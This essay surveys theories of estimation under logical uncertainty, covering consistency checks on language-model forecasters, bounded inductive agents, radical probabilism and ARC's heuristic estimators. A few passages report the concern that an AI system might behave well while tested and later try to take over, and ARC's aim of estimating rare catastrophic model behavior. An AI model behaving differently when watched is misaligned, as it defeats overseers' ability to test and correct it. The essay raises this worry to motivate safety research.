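Optimal estimators always exist if the algorithm may receive a long enough advice string for each size, under a somewhat looser condition on ε. The string contains the best short program for questions of that size. Finding that program may take a great deal of computation or be impossible. A more practical result covers problems for which a fast algorithm can generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. For instance, an algorithm can easily multiply two primes and ask about the factors of the product. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every short program on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

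Kosoy restricts the theory to questions like whether 7614829 is prime, because a fixed amount of work would settle a bet on the answer. Nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on whether odd perfect numbers exist (odd numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors), and Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability.

### Do more consistent forecasters score better?

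*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests how consistency relates to accuracy in AI language models. The researchers wanted to evaluate forecasts about distant events without waiting for the outcomes. Their questions concern world events, not mathematics. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, using 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy.

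They used these questions to build 500 groups of logically related questions for each of ten consistency checks, and asked each model the questions in a group separately. To measure inconsistency, they treated the answers as prices at an automated market maker with a $1 subsidy and calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. If a model assigns 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation, that profit is about 1 cent, and they counted any profit of at least that amount as a failure. If the model assigns 0.6 to both, the profit is about 4 cents.

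They then compared each forecaster's average inconsistency with its Brier score, leaving out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
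| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Error rates on a general test of academic knowledge correlated with the models' Brier scores nearly as strongly as the combined consistency checks did, at 0.55 and 0.38. Paleka and colleagues accept that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relation. The check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with Brier scores than the knowledge test did, possibly because a forecaster can't pass it just by hedging. Answering 50% to everything satisfies the rule for negations, but it breaks the rule for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

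A more direct test is to make a forecaster more consistent and see whether its accuracy improves. Paleka and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Their program asked the model several related questions, adjusted the answers to remove the guaranteed profit, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

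This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions but not a better score on each. If A is true, changing the probabilities of A and "not A" from 0.6 each to 0.5 each improves the score for "not A" from 0.36 to 0.25 but worsens the score for A from 0.16 to 0.25. Someone who keeps only the answer about A may therefore be worse off after the change.

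*Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) applies the laws of probability to a model's internal representations instead of its written answers. The recovered probabilities were coherent, and they were better for models whose own judgments were more coherent.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used questions with exactly known probabilities, which allows a comparison within a single model. Each question came with records, such as the past reliability of a news source. Potash asked seven models directly for the probability of a claim. In separate calls, the models were also asked how likely the source was to be careful, how likely the claim was if the source was careful, and how likely it was if the source was not. Combining the answers from the separate calls gives a second estimate of the claim's probability.

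In every model, larger gaps between the two estimates went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same number are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. A small gap is much less informative, because both estimates can be wrong in the same way. For example, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26 on a logarithmic scale of odds, but their average errors were 0.41 and 0.73.

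Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both consistency and accuracy. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news, on 1,587 questions from a public benchmark. For each question they generated a group of related ones, such as its negation and a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts in a group, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and discouraged large changes to the forecasts.

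| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums that must equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Combining ten runs of the original forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistency alone accounts for little of the gain. Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts, as in the proof of the dominance theorem, removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Combining ten runs improved the score more, even though it left more than half of the violations. The untrained language model made its forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate, like the forecaster who changes 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.6 when A is true. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement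 fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the improvement came from information in the reasoning that the probabilities did not contain.

Consistency checks are attractive for mathematical conjectures, as they are for distant events, because the answer may take decades. But a tester can check only the logical relations that somebody already knows. The reasoner who expects 91% of the digits of π to be nines would pass all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used.

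## Must a good method use probabilities at all?

The coherence standard applies only to methods that output probabilities, because it compares those probabilities with one another. The performance standard can also apply to a method that only makes choices, because we can add up the rewards from those choices. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, sets a standard for agents that don't assign probabilities to sentences and only estimate, each day, the reward they are about to receive.

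### Promises and tests

Each day the agent picks one option from a finite list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this. The agent aims only for a high reward today, even if today's choice will make tomorrow's options worse.

Many "hypotheses" compete to advise the agent. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. It must run within a chosen time limit, such as a fixed multiple of t² steps on day t. Write eₜ for the agent's estimate on day t and rₜ for its reward. The agent is rational, relative to these hypotheses, if it meets two conditions:

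- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T days must be at most zero in the limit as T grows.
- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis on any day when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it needs evidence from test days, when it took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the test days so far. On the days of rejection, this record must fall toward minus infinity.

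These conditions are slightly weaker than requiring the agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, because the agent needn't test a hypothesis that outpromises it on only finitely many days. For example, if the options are guaranteed rewards of 1/3 and 2/3, the agent can ignore a hypothesis that recommends the 1/3 option and accurately promises 1/3.

### Betting on digits of π

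Suppose that on day t the agent can either bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or take a sure payment. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. If the agent can't predict the digits, it should bet on the days with 0.3 and take the payment on the days with 0.7, which earns 0.6 on average. Always betting or always taking the payment would earn about 0.5.

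The first condition alone doesn't produce this behavior. An agent could bet every day and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, and its average estimate would still match its average reward.

Suppose the agent also considers a hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some day on, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.3 and 0.7 on the respective days.

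Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Each test pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis's record improves by about 0.01 per test, and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same goes for hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.5 on the days with 0.3 and at least 0.7 on the others, an average of 0.6. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must earn 0.6 on average, which requires choosing the better option on all but a vanishing fraction of days.

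The agent never has to state a probability of 50% for a digit. It can also permanently reject the hypothesis that 91% of decimal digits are nines, if the digits continue as they have so far. That hypothesis promises 0.91 for a bet on a nine, about 0.81 more than the bet pays on average.

The agent still needs some estimates. Suppose it chooses between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 on odd days, and between 0.6 and 0.9 on even days. One policy takes the largest reward. Another takes the smallest reward above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent tried the first policy only on odd days and the second only on even days, it would record averages of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefer the second, which is worse. Promises prevent this mistake. On even days the first policy comes with a promise of 0.9, and the agent can't keep rejecting that promise unless tests show that it is false.

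### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues build an agent that meets the conditions by holding a daily auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward, so a hypothesis that overestimates its rewards runs out of money.

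Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that early bad luck can't exclude it forever. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without bound over time, but the combined allowance of all hypotheses, averaged over the days so far, must shrink to zero. The accounts never fall below zero, so the agent's total overestimation up to any day is at most the total allowance given out by then.

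Unlike the logical induction criterion, this construction limits an average error after a specific number of days. The paper's example gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. The table compares this rule with one that gives larger allowances and meets the same requirements.

| Allowance for hypothesis i on day n | Largest possible average overestimate after 1,000 days | Days until hypothesis 10 has received 0.5 |
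|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.012 | about 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.10 | about 660 |

If hypothesis 10 has the best advice but an honest rival already bids nearly 0.5, the first rule could take about 90 trillion years to give hypothesis 10 a chance, at one decision per second. The second rule gives it a chance within two years at one decision per day, but also funds much more bad advice. When Filan (2023) asked Oesterheld in an interview how quickly such agents converge, Oesterheld named the same tradeoff between how soon the agent funds a good hypothesis and how much it spends on exploring others.

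The auction itself takes little computation. If the hypotheses run in quadratic time, the agent's running time can be quadratic times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. The agent must be slower than the hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would keep rejecting it without ever testing it. Filan recalled that the published logical induction algorithm takes roughly doubly exponential time. Oesterheld explained that it has to find prices for many sentences that all balance at once, whereas an auction only has to find the largest bid.

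### When the environment predicts the agent

The argument about the sure payment works in general. Suppose one option gives a reward of at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and an efficient program can identify that option and calculate Lₜ. The agent's long-run average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards are pseudorandom with a known average, such as the bet on π.

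These guarantees hold even if the environment can predict the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options. The first gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here. If it knew it would take the first option, the second would be worth 1, so it would take the second instead. If it knew it would take the second, the second would be worth 0, so it would take the first. The bounded agent learns to take the first option, because a hypothesis that predicts 0.5 for that option is always right.

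The same behavior scores differently when measured by regret. An agent that always takes the 0.5 forgoes an apparent 1 every day. If it takes the 0.5 on a fraction q of days, it earns q/2 per day on average. With the same offers, it would have averaged 0.5 by always taking the 0.5, and q by always taking the other option. Its average regret is therefore at least 0.25, whatever q is. It can achieve low regret only by making random choices that the environment can't predict.

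Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, partly because lowering regret can also lower the agent's reward. They use a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor sets the rewards according to what it expects the agent to do. If the agent takes option A with probability p, A pays 0.25 + p/2, and B pays p/4 more than A.

| Probability of taking A | Expected reward | Expected regret |
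|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The agent with no regret earns a third as much as the agent with the most regret. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, and some would take B, because once the predictor has acted, the reward for B is always at least as large as the reward for A. Even so, the example shows that people who judge methods by performance still have to decide whether to count rewards that nobody received, as regret does, or only those the agent received, as the bounded theory does.

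### The folk theorem

Oesterheld and colleagues also let two of these agents play a game against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee at least 0.3 by defecting.

Their folk theorem shows that each agent's average reward will be at least the amount it can guarantee in this way. It also shows that for any mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than that, some pair of agents meeting the criterion will play that mixture, or one as close to it as desired. Two agents could therefore cooperate nearly all the time and earn about 0.7 each. Another pair could alternate between both cooperating and only the second one cooperating, and earn about 0.85 and 0.35. Standard regret-minimizing learners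 end up defecting instead. In other folk theorems, players cooperate for fear of later punishment, but these agents care only about the current round.

The proof relies on the agents' freedom to decide when to run tests. A hypothesis that predicts a reward of 1 for defecting would be right if the other player cooperated. In the proof, the agents set aside a small share of rounds for tests, and the other player defects in those rounds. The agent testing the hypothesis then earns 0.3 instead of 1, which worsens the hypothesis's record and allows the agent to reject it. The criterion permits this arrangement, but nothing suggests that two agents would arrive at it on their own.

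Oesterheld told Filan that the agents in some simple experiments generally learned to defect. A deterministic agent that plays an exact copy of itself does learn to cooperate, because whenever it defects, the copy defects too. But cooperation can fail if the hypotheses in the two agents act independently, for instance by basing their choices on different random-looking details of their surroundings.

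### What the agent loses without probabilities

The theory borrows its use of competing programs from logical induction, but it scores something else.

| | Logical induction | Bounded inductive rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A price for every sentence | One choice and one estimate a day |
| Competitors | Traders that buy and sell shares | Hypotheses that recommend and promise |
| What the criterion measures | A trader's net worth in every plausible world | Rewards the agent actually receives |
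| Cost of trying a bad competitor | A small bet | Following bad advice |
| Long-run behavior | The price of each sentence settles | Good choices on nearly all days |

Both theories let the competitors specialize. A hypothesis can bid zero on most decisions and bid more only once in 10,000, when it detects a problem it can solve. A method that only learns which expert is best overall can't use this specialized knowledge.

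A competing hypothesis is harder to test when it gives advice, because the agent has to follow the advice. One can ignore a forecast and still check later whether it was right, but someone who ignores advice to exercise never finds out whether it was good. The bounded agent must therefore sometimes follow hypotheses with terrible records. Oesterheld considered an agent that has to name a price each day for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. It will say 50 cents on nearly all days, but it will also give every other available answer, including $1, infinitely often. A logical inductor's price for a sentence, by contrast, eventually settles.

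The larger loss is coherence. Logical inductors must assign related sentences probabilities that fit together, even if nobody has to act on them. The bounded agent produces only an estimate for today's decision, so someone who wants to know which of two unproved lemmas is more likely to be true must first turn the question into a choice with a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply coherence properties like those of logical inductors.

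Choosing the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor doesn't work either. A bet on an option's reward settles only if the agent takes that option, so a mistaken belief that an option is bad can last forever. Occasional random choices would solve this, and the three authors conjecture that a logical inductor with pseudorandom choices could be turned into an agent that meets their criterion.

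### Experts that need not be rational

In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, Filan calls both theories frequentist because the competing "experts" have this freedom. Filan doesn't think limited computation is enough to make a method frequentist, since algorithms for Bayesian networks also finish in finite time.

A Bayesian mixture also combines many hypotheses, but each must assign a probability to every possible next observation, whereas a trader can decline to bet on most questions. Traders are more like scientific theories in this respect, since we don't expect a theory of tides to predict earthquakes.

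Filan's reason is about how the methods work, whereas the argument from unconditional properties is about how people evaluate them. A method of one kind can be evaluated by the standards of another, as when Gelman applies frequentist standards to ordinary Bayesian methods.

### Should theory prescribe a method's form?

In the same debate, Garriga-Alonso prefers to start with an algorithm that seems sensible and work out what it guarantees. Garriga-Alonso thinks that requiring the algorithm to represent its beliefs as a probability distribution excludes good methods, because some beliefs don't fit into a distribution and because keeping probabilities consistent takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. A commenter's example of a belief that doesn't fit is doubt about whether one has confused two possible outcomes. A distribution is defined over a list of outcomes, so it has no natural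 place for doubts about the list.

Garriga-Alonso also points to machine learning, where Bayesian neural networks need far more computation than ordinary ones to get the same or worse results. Filan shares that impression but doesn't count it as a victory for frequentism, because machine learning researchers understand too little about how their systems will behave in new situations. A system might "play nice while you're being tested" and then try to take over the world. Trying many algorithms and keeping those that work wouldn't reveal this, so researchers need either a theory that helps them avoid such algorithms or a way to inspect a system's inner workings.

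Filan doubts that the theory should be Bayesian, because understanding a Bayesian reasoner requires knowing which events it assigns probabilities to, and these events could be strange and hard to interpret. Filan and Garriga-Alonso agreed that frequentism has the virtue of describing algorithms people can run, and that future theories should do this while also giving useful guidance. But Filan thinks Bayesian reasoning is the best possible method for reasoners with unlimited computation, while Garriga-Alonso thinks some of their beliefs would still not fit into a probability distribution.

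Filan's worry also applies to the bounded agents. A hypothesis could make accurate promises for years, build up a balance of 1, and then win an auction by promising 1 for an option that pays 0. Over a million days, this one failure lowers the agent's average reward by at most one millionth, so the theorems allow it. The failure would hardly matter in a small bet on digits, but it would matter a great deal if the choice were irreversible. Requiring coherent probabilities wouldn't help, because a coherent agent can also plan to behave well only while someone is testing it.

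Both theories also do poorly on Garriga-Alonso's own test. Garriga-Alonso distrusts theorems about infinite data because they don't describe what happens in finite time, and most results about logical inductors and bounded agents are of that kind. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that no theory could determine in general how best to use ten hours of computing or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. They therefore require only that an agent learn over a long sequence of decisions.

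### Keeping probabilities but giving up Bayesian updating

Logical induction gives up less than the bounded theory. It keeps probabilities but drops the rule that a reasoner should change them only by conditioning on evidence. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) defends dropping this rule, using a philosophy that Richard Jeffrey developed with no interest in limited computation. Demski treats logical induction as one way to work out that philosophy in detail.

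Jeffrey rejected the assumptions that only observations can justify a change of belief and that a reasoner must be certain of what it has observed. The Dutch book argument for conditioning assumes that the bookmaker knows how the reasoner will respond to the evidence. Demski concludes that the argument applies only to people who already know how they will update. A mathematician who thinks about a conjecture for another week doesn't know beforehand how their beliefs will change.

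The constraints that remain are much like those that logical inductors satisfy. Probabilities must eventually settle, and they must match, on average, what the reasoner expects to believe later. Logical induction adds calibration, so a reasoner whose 80% forecasts keep coming true 90% of the time should raise them, even without a hypothesis that explains the error. Dawid saw such corrections as a departure from coherence, but Demski regards them as ordinary good reasoning.

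Demski uses a fair coin to show how conditioning can go wrong. Suppose a Bayesian considers only two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or that it lands heads 40% of the time, and starts by giving them equal probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ahead by ten, the Bayesian is 98% sure of the 60% coin. But with a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal again infinitely often, and each time the Bayesian is back at 50%. The Bayesian never settles on either possibility and never learns from having changed its mind so many times.

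The damage to its forecasts is modest. Forecasting 60% or 40% for a fair coin gives an average Brier score of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50%. A Bayesian can also repair the prior by adding the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Demski answers with a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, which again keeps a simple prior from settling. The Bayesian can add that pattern too, and Demski isn't sure who would win if this exchange continued. But two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both have a perfect model of the other, so the truth must be missing from at least one player's hypotheses.

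Demski also objects to scoring forecasts only when the answer arrives. Suppose a theorem prover announces one result after another. A program that runs the same prover slightly faster can have each answer ready just in time and get a perfect score, even though it could not predict any of the answers earlier. Logical induction also tests the earlier prices, because traders can bet long before there is a proof.

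In spite of all this, Demski calls radical probabilism Bayesian "in the most important sense", because it treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

### The Bayesian reply

One defense of conditioning is that any change of belief can be described as a Bayesian update on some suitable evidence. For instance, a Bayesian would raise a probability from 50% to 60% after seeing evidence that favors the statement by 3 to 2. *Radical Probabilism* makes this point itself. But if we can invent the evidence afterward, we can describe nearly any change this way, sensible or foolish, so the description gives no reason to prefer one change to another.

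A better reply is that Bayesian thinking helps people find good methods and diagnose bad ones. A practicing Bayesian who commented on *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* pointed out that a frequentist estimator can be any function of the data, and that the usual goals for estimators can conflict. Requiring a prior leaves far fewer methods to choose from, and the commenter has found that these usually include good ones. The essay's author agreed that this is probably the greatest practical advantage of Bayesian methods, at least for simple problems.

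The statistician Radford Neal gave an example in the comments on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*. Another commenter had argued that sensible-looking priors for neural networks fail, because an infinitely wide network with random weights has no internal features to represent patterns in the data. Neal replied that this happens only if the weights have finite variance. With infinite variance, which he had recommended 30 years earlier, single units can capture important features. People could see from the poor result that the original prior didn't express what they believed about such networks, and so they could see what to change.

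Neal describes Bayesian work as a loop in which one chooses a model and a prior, computes the results, compares them with one's own judgment and perhaps with new data, and revises whatever seems wrong. Neal accepts that large language models are too big for anything close to true Bayesian inference, and credits their success to trial and error.

This is a strong case for using priors as a design tool, but it doesn't establish that a finished method must represent its beliefs as a distribution. Neal's loop also relies on a check against fresh data. Neal says that Bayesian theory doesn't require this check but that human error and limited computing power make it advisable. The bounded theory reaches part of the Bayesian recommendation by different reasoning. A Bayesian choosing among lotteries whose average payoffs an efficient program can calculate would maximize expected reward and so pick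 the best one. The bounded agent learns to do equally well because following hypotheses that recommend that lottery yields the promised rewards.

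## Which standard has worked better for heuristic estimators?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has applied both standards to the same problem. It is looking for an algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from the kind of informal argument mathematicians use when they have no proof. Until 2024 its researchers mainly looked for properties that such estimates should have, most of them about whether the estimates are consistent with one another. In 2025 they began asking whether the estimates are at least as accurate as random sampling.

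### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this kind of argument with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/ln² N, so there should be about N/ln² N pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

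The presumption of independence is the default of multiplying two events' probabilities when nothing is known about how the events are related, and revising the result if a connection turns up. Twin primes, x and x + 2, have such a connection. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other connections lower the chance, but the net effect is to raise the estimate by about 30%, from about 5,200 to about 6,900 for pairs below a million. The actual number is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap arises because the estimate uses the frequency of primes near a million, and smaller numbers are prime more often.

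Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that for more than 75% of them they could find an argument of this kind that convinced them.

Such arguments can also fail completely. The same calculation predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The method therefore gives a false claim a probability of 100% until someone adds the argument about even numbers. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and they require coherence but not calibration. Their probabilities account for bad luck but not for the chance that a later argument will overturn the estimate.

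### Six properties that no known estimator had

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate, written G(Y | Π). It resembles a program that checks proofs, except that it always gives an answer, even if the arguments settle nothing. It doesn't look for arguments of its own. The 2022 paper lists six properties that it should have:

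- **Constants.** The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that Y is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has no bearing on Y doesn't change the estimate of Y.
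- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six, and they could state the fourth and sixth only informally. To show how easily a plausible method fails, they considered one that takes the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nothing more can be proven about them, the method gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

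The list leaves out a requirement that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why this would be too strict. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculation, a sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 should change the estimate to 90.5. The true sum is 78, so a correct argument has increased the error from 12 to 12.5. A fair test of accuracy therefore has to average over many arguments or many problems.

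By 2024, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still considered linearity and respect for proofs sound, but their *Research update* described estimators that satisfy both and behave unreasonably. Coherence had the same problem with the digits of π, where it allowed the 91% forecasts for nines.

### Errors that an estimator can't predict

The 2024 paper adds a requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. A Bayesian who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, and Christiano and colleagues wanted something similar for heuristic estimators. They first tried a property called iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

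G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with square roots, someone who has worked out only the digit for √101 estimates the sum at 90.5. If asked to estimate the answer they would give after also working out the digit for √102, they should again say 90.5, because they can't tell which way that digit will move their answer.

Error orthogonality is a more demanding property. For any expressions X and Y, and any sets Π₁ and Π₂ that are both part of Π, it requires that

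G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of something else. If the estimator expected their product to be positive, it would expect to improve its estimate of Y by adding a small multiple of its estimate of X, so it should already have done so. This argument requires Π₂ to be part of Π. Suppose the estimate of Y is 90 because Π is empty, and X is the sixth decimal of √101, with an estimate of 4.5. Someone who has calculated that digit expects Y to be 90.5, and so expects the product to be 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25. That isn't a fault in the original estimate, which was made without the calculation.

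Both properties are easy to satisfy in a useless way. A program could check whether the question is about its own later estimate and, if so, return its present estimate. It would then satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", however bad its estimates are. The properties also do little to constrain estimates for simple problems, because every equation they yield contains the estimator's own code. Logical inductors have a similar property, self-trust, which was reassuring mainly because other theorems limit their bias.

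### Why ARC rejected accuracy

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its errors with their actual average over some distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where E is the average over expressions Y drawn from the distribution. If X is 1, this means that the average error is zero. For other choices of X, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce the average squared error. Optimal polynomial-time estimators satisfy a condition like this approximately.

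For example, let Y be 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3b has an average error of zero. But it isn't accurate with respect to a, because its error is 2a, and the average of 2a × a is 2 rather than 0. Adding 2a to the estimator makes it exact.

Requiring accuracy would also give the estimator a way to combine arguments, since linear regression finds the weighted sum of several estimates that is accurate with respect to all of them. The 2024 paper tests this on two problems and reports difficulties with both.

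One problem was to estimate the average product of n normally distributed quantities that may be correlated. The exact answer is a sum with one term for each way of dividing the quantities into pairs. There are 3 terms for four quantities and 654,729,075 for twenty. An argument can consist of adding up some of the terms and using the result as an estimate of the whole sum. Suppose two arguments each cover 1,000 terms, and the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the arguments have no terms in common, regression adds their results. If they cover the same terms, it averages the results. If they share 500 terms, it multiplies each result by 2/3 before adding.

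So regression requires the number of terms the arguments share. A short formula can cover an exponentially large number of terms. Christiano and colleagues prove that calculating the overlap in such cases is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a general logic puzzle, which nobody expects an efficient program to do. Their proof covers only weighted sums of the estimates. They conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the estimates is accurate either, but leave open whether one could be approximately accurate.

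The other problem was the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplies them, and adds up the results for every possible choice. Three quick estimates use the sums of the rows, the sums of the columns and the sum of the whole table. For two-by-two tables whose entries are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, regression gives

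0.8 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.4 × whole-table estimate.

A natural alternative multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-table estimate.

| Table of numbers | Permanent | Regression | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 in the top row and 3, 4 below | 10 | 13 | 10.08 |
| 10, 0 in the top row and 0, 0 below | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent, so an estimate of −5 is absurd. The alternative looks better here, but it isn't accurate over any natural distribution of tables. ARC rejected accuracy as the standard for these reasons.

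This was a failure of a performance requirement, since accuracy concerns actual errors. The regression formula works as intended on average, over tables with positive and negative entries. Accuracy is also too weak in one respect, because large errors can cancel out and leave an average error of zero. In the problem with normal quantities, the answer is equally likely to be positive or negative, so always answering 0 gives an average error of zero.

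### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose a different performance requirement in 2025. *Competing with sampling* compares an estimator with sampling, the ordinary method of estimating an average by trying random cases. ARC wants to know how often an AI model would do something catastrophic, and sampling is impractical if that happens very rarely. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and seeing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total.

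Let M be a function with parameters θ, such as a neural network with its weights. The goal is to estimate E[M], its average output over random inputs. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var[M], where Var[M] is the variance of the output. With an output that is 0 or 1 equally often, 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. ARC first proposed that for every kind of function there is an estimator G with

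(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M])² ≤ ε² × Var[M],

which takes no longer than the 1/ε² runs, up to a constant factor. Here π is "advice", an explanation of how the function works, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ. ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it deduces its answer from the function's structure instead of extrapolating from examples.

This should be possible because a large enough discrepancy must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation suggests that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the circuit uses the same input in two places, the advice can include this fact, and the estimator can correct its calculation without any runs. Or the output may depend on only ten of the input bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The advice then lists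 the ten bits, and the estimator checks the combinations. If it has time for only 512 of them, it counts half of the rest as giving 1. Its expected squared error is about 0.00012, compared with 0.00049 for 512 random runs.

This version of the principle has an obvious loophole, because the advice can simply state the average. To close it, ARC gave the function a second input, a "context" c, which the estimator sees but whoever writes the advice does not. The inequality became

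E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over random contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over the other input, x. If the context has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages to estimate, and short advice can't list them all. With a context of three bits, it could still list all eight.

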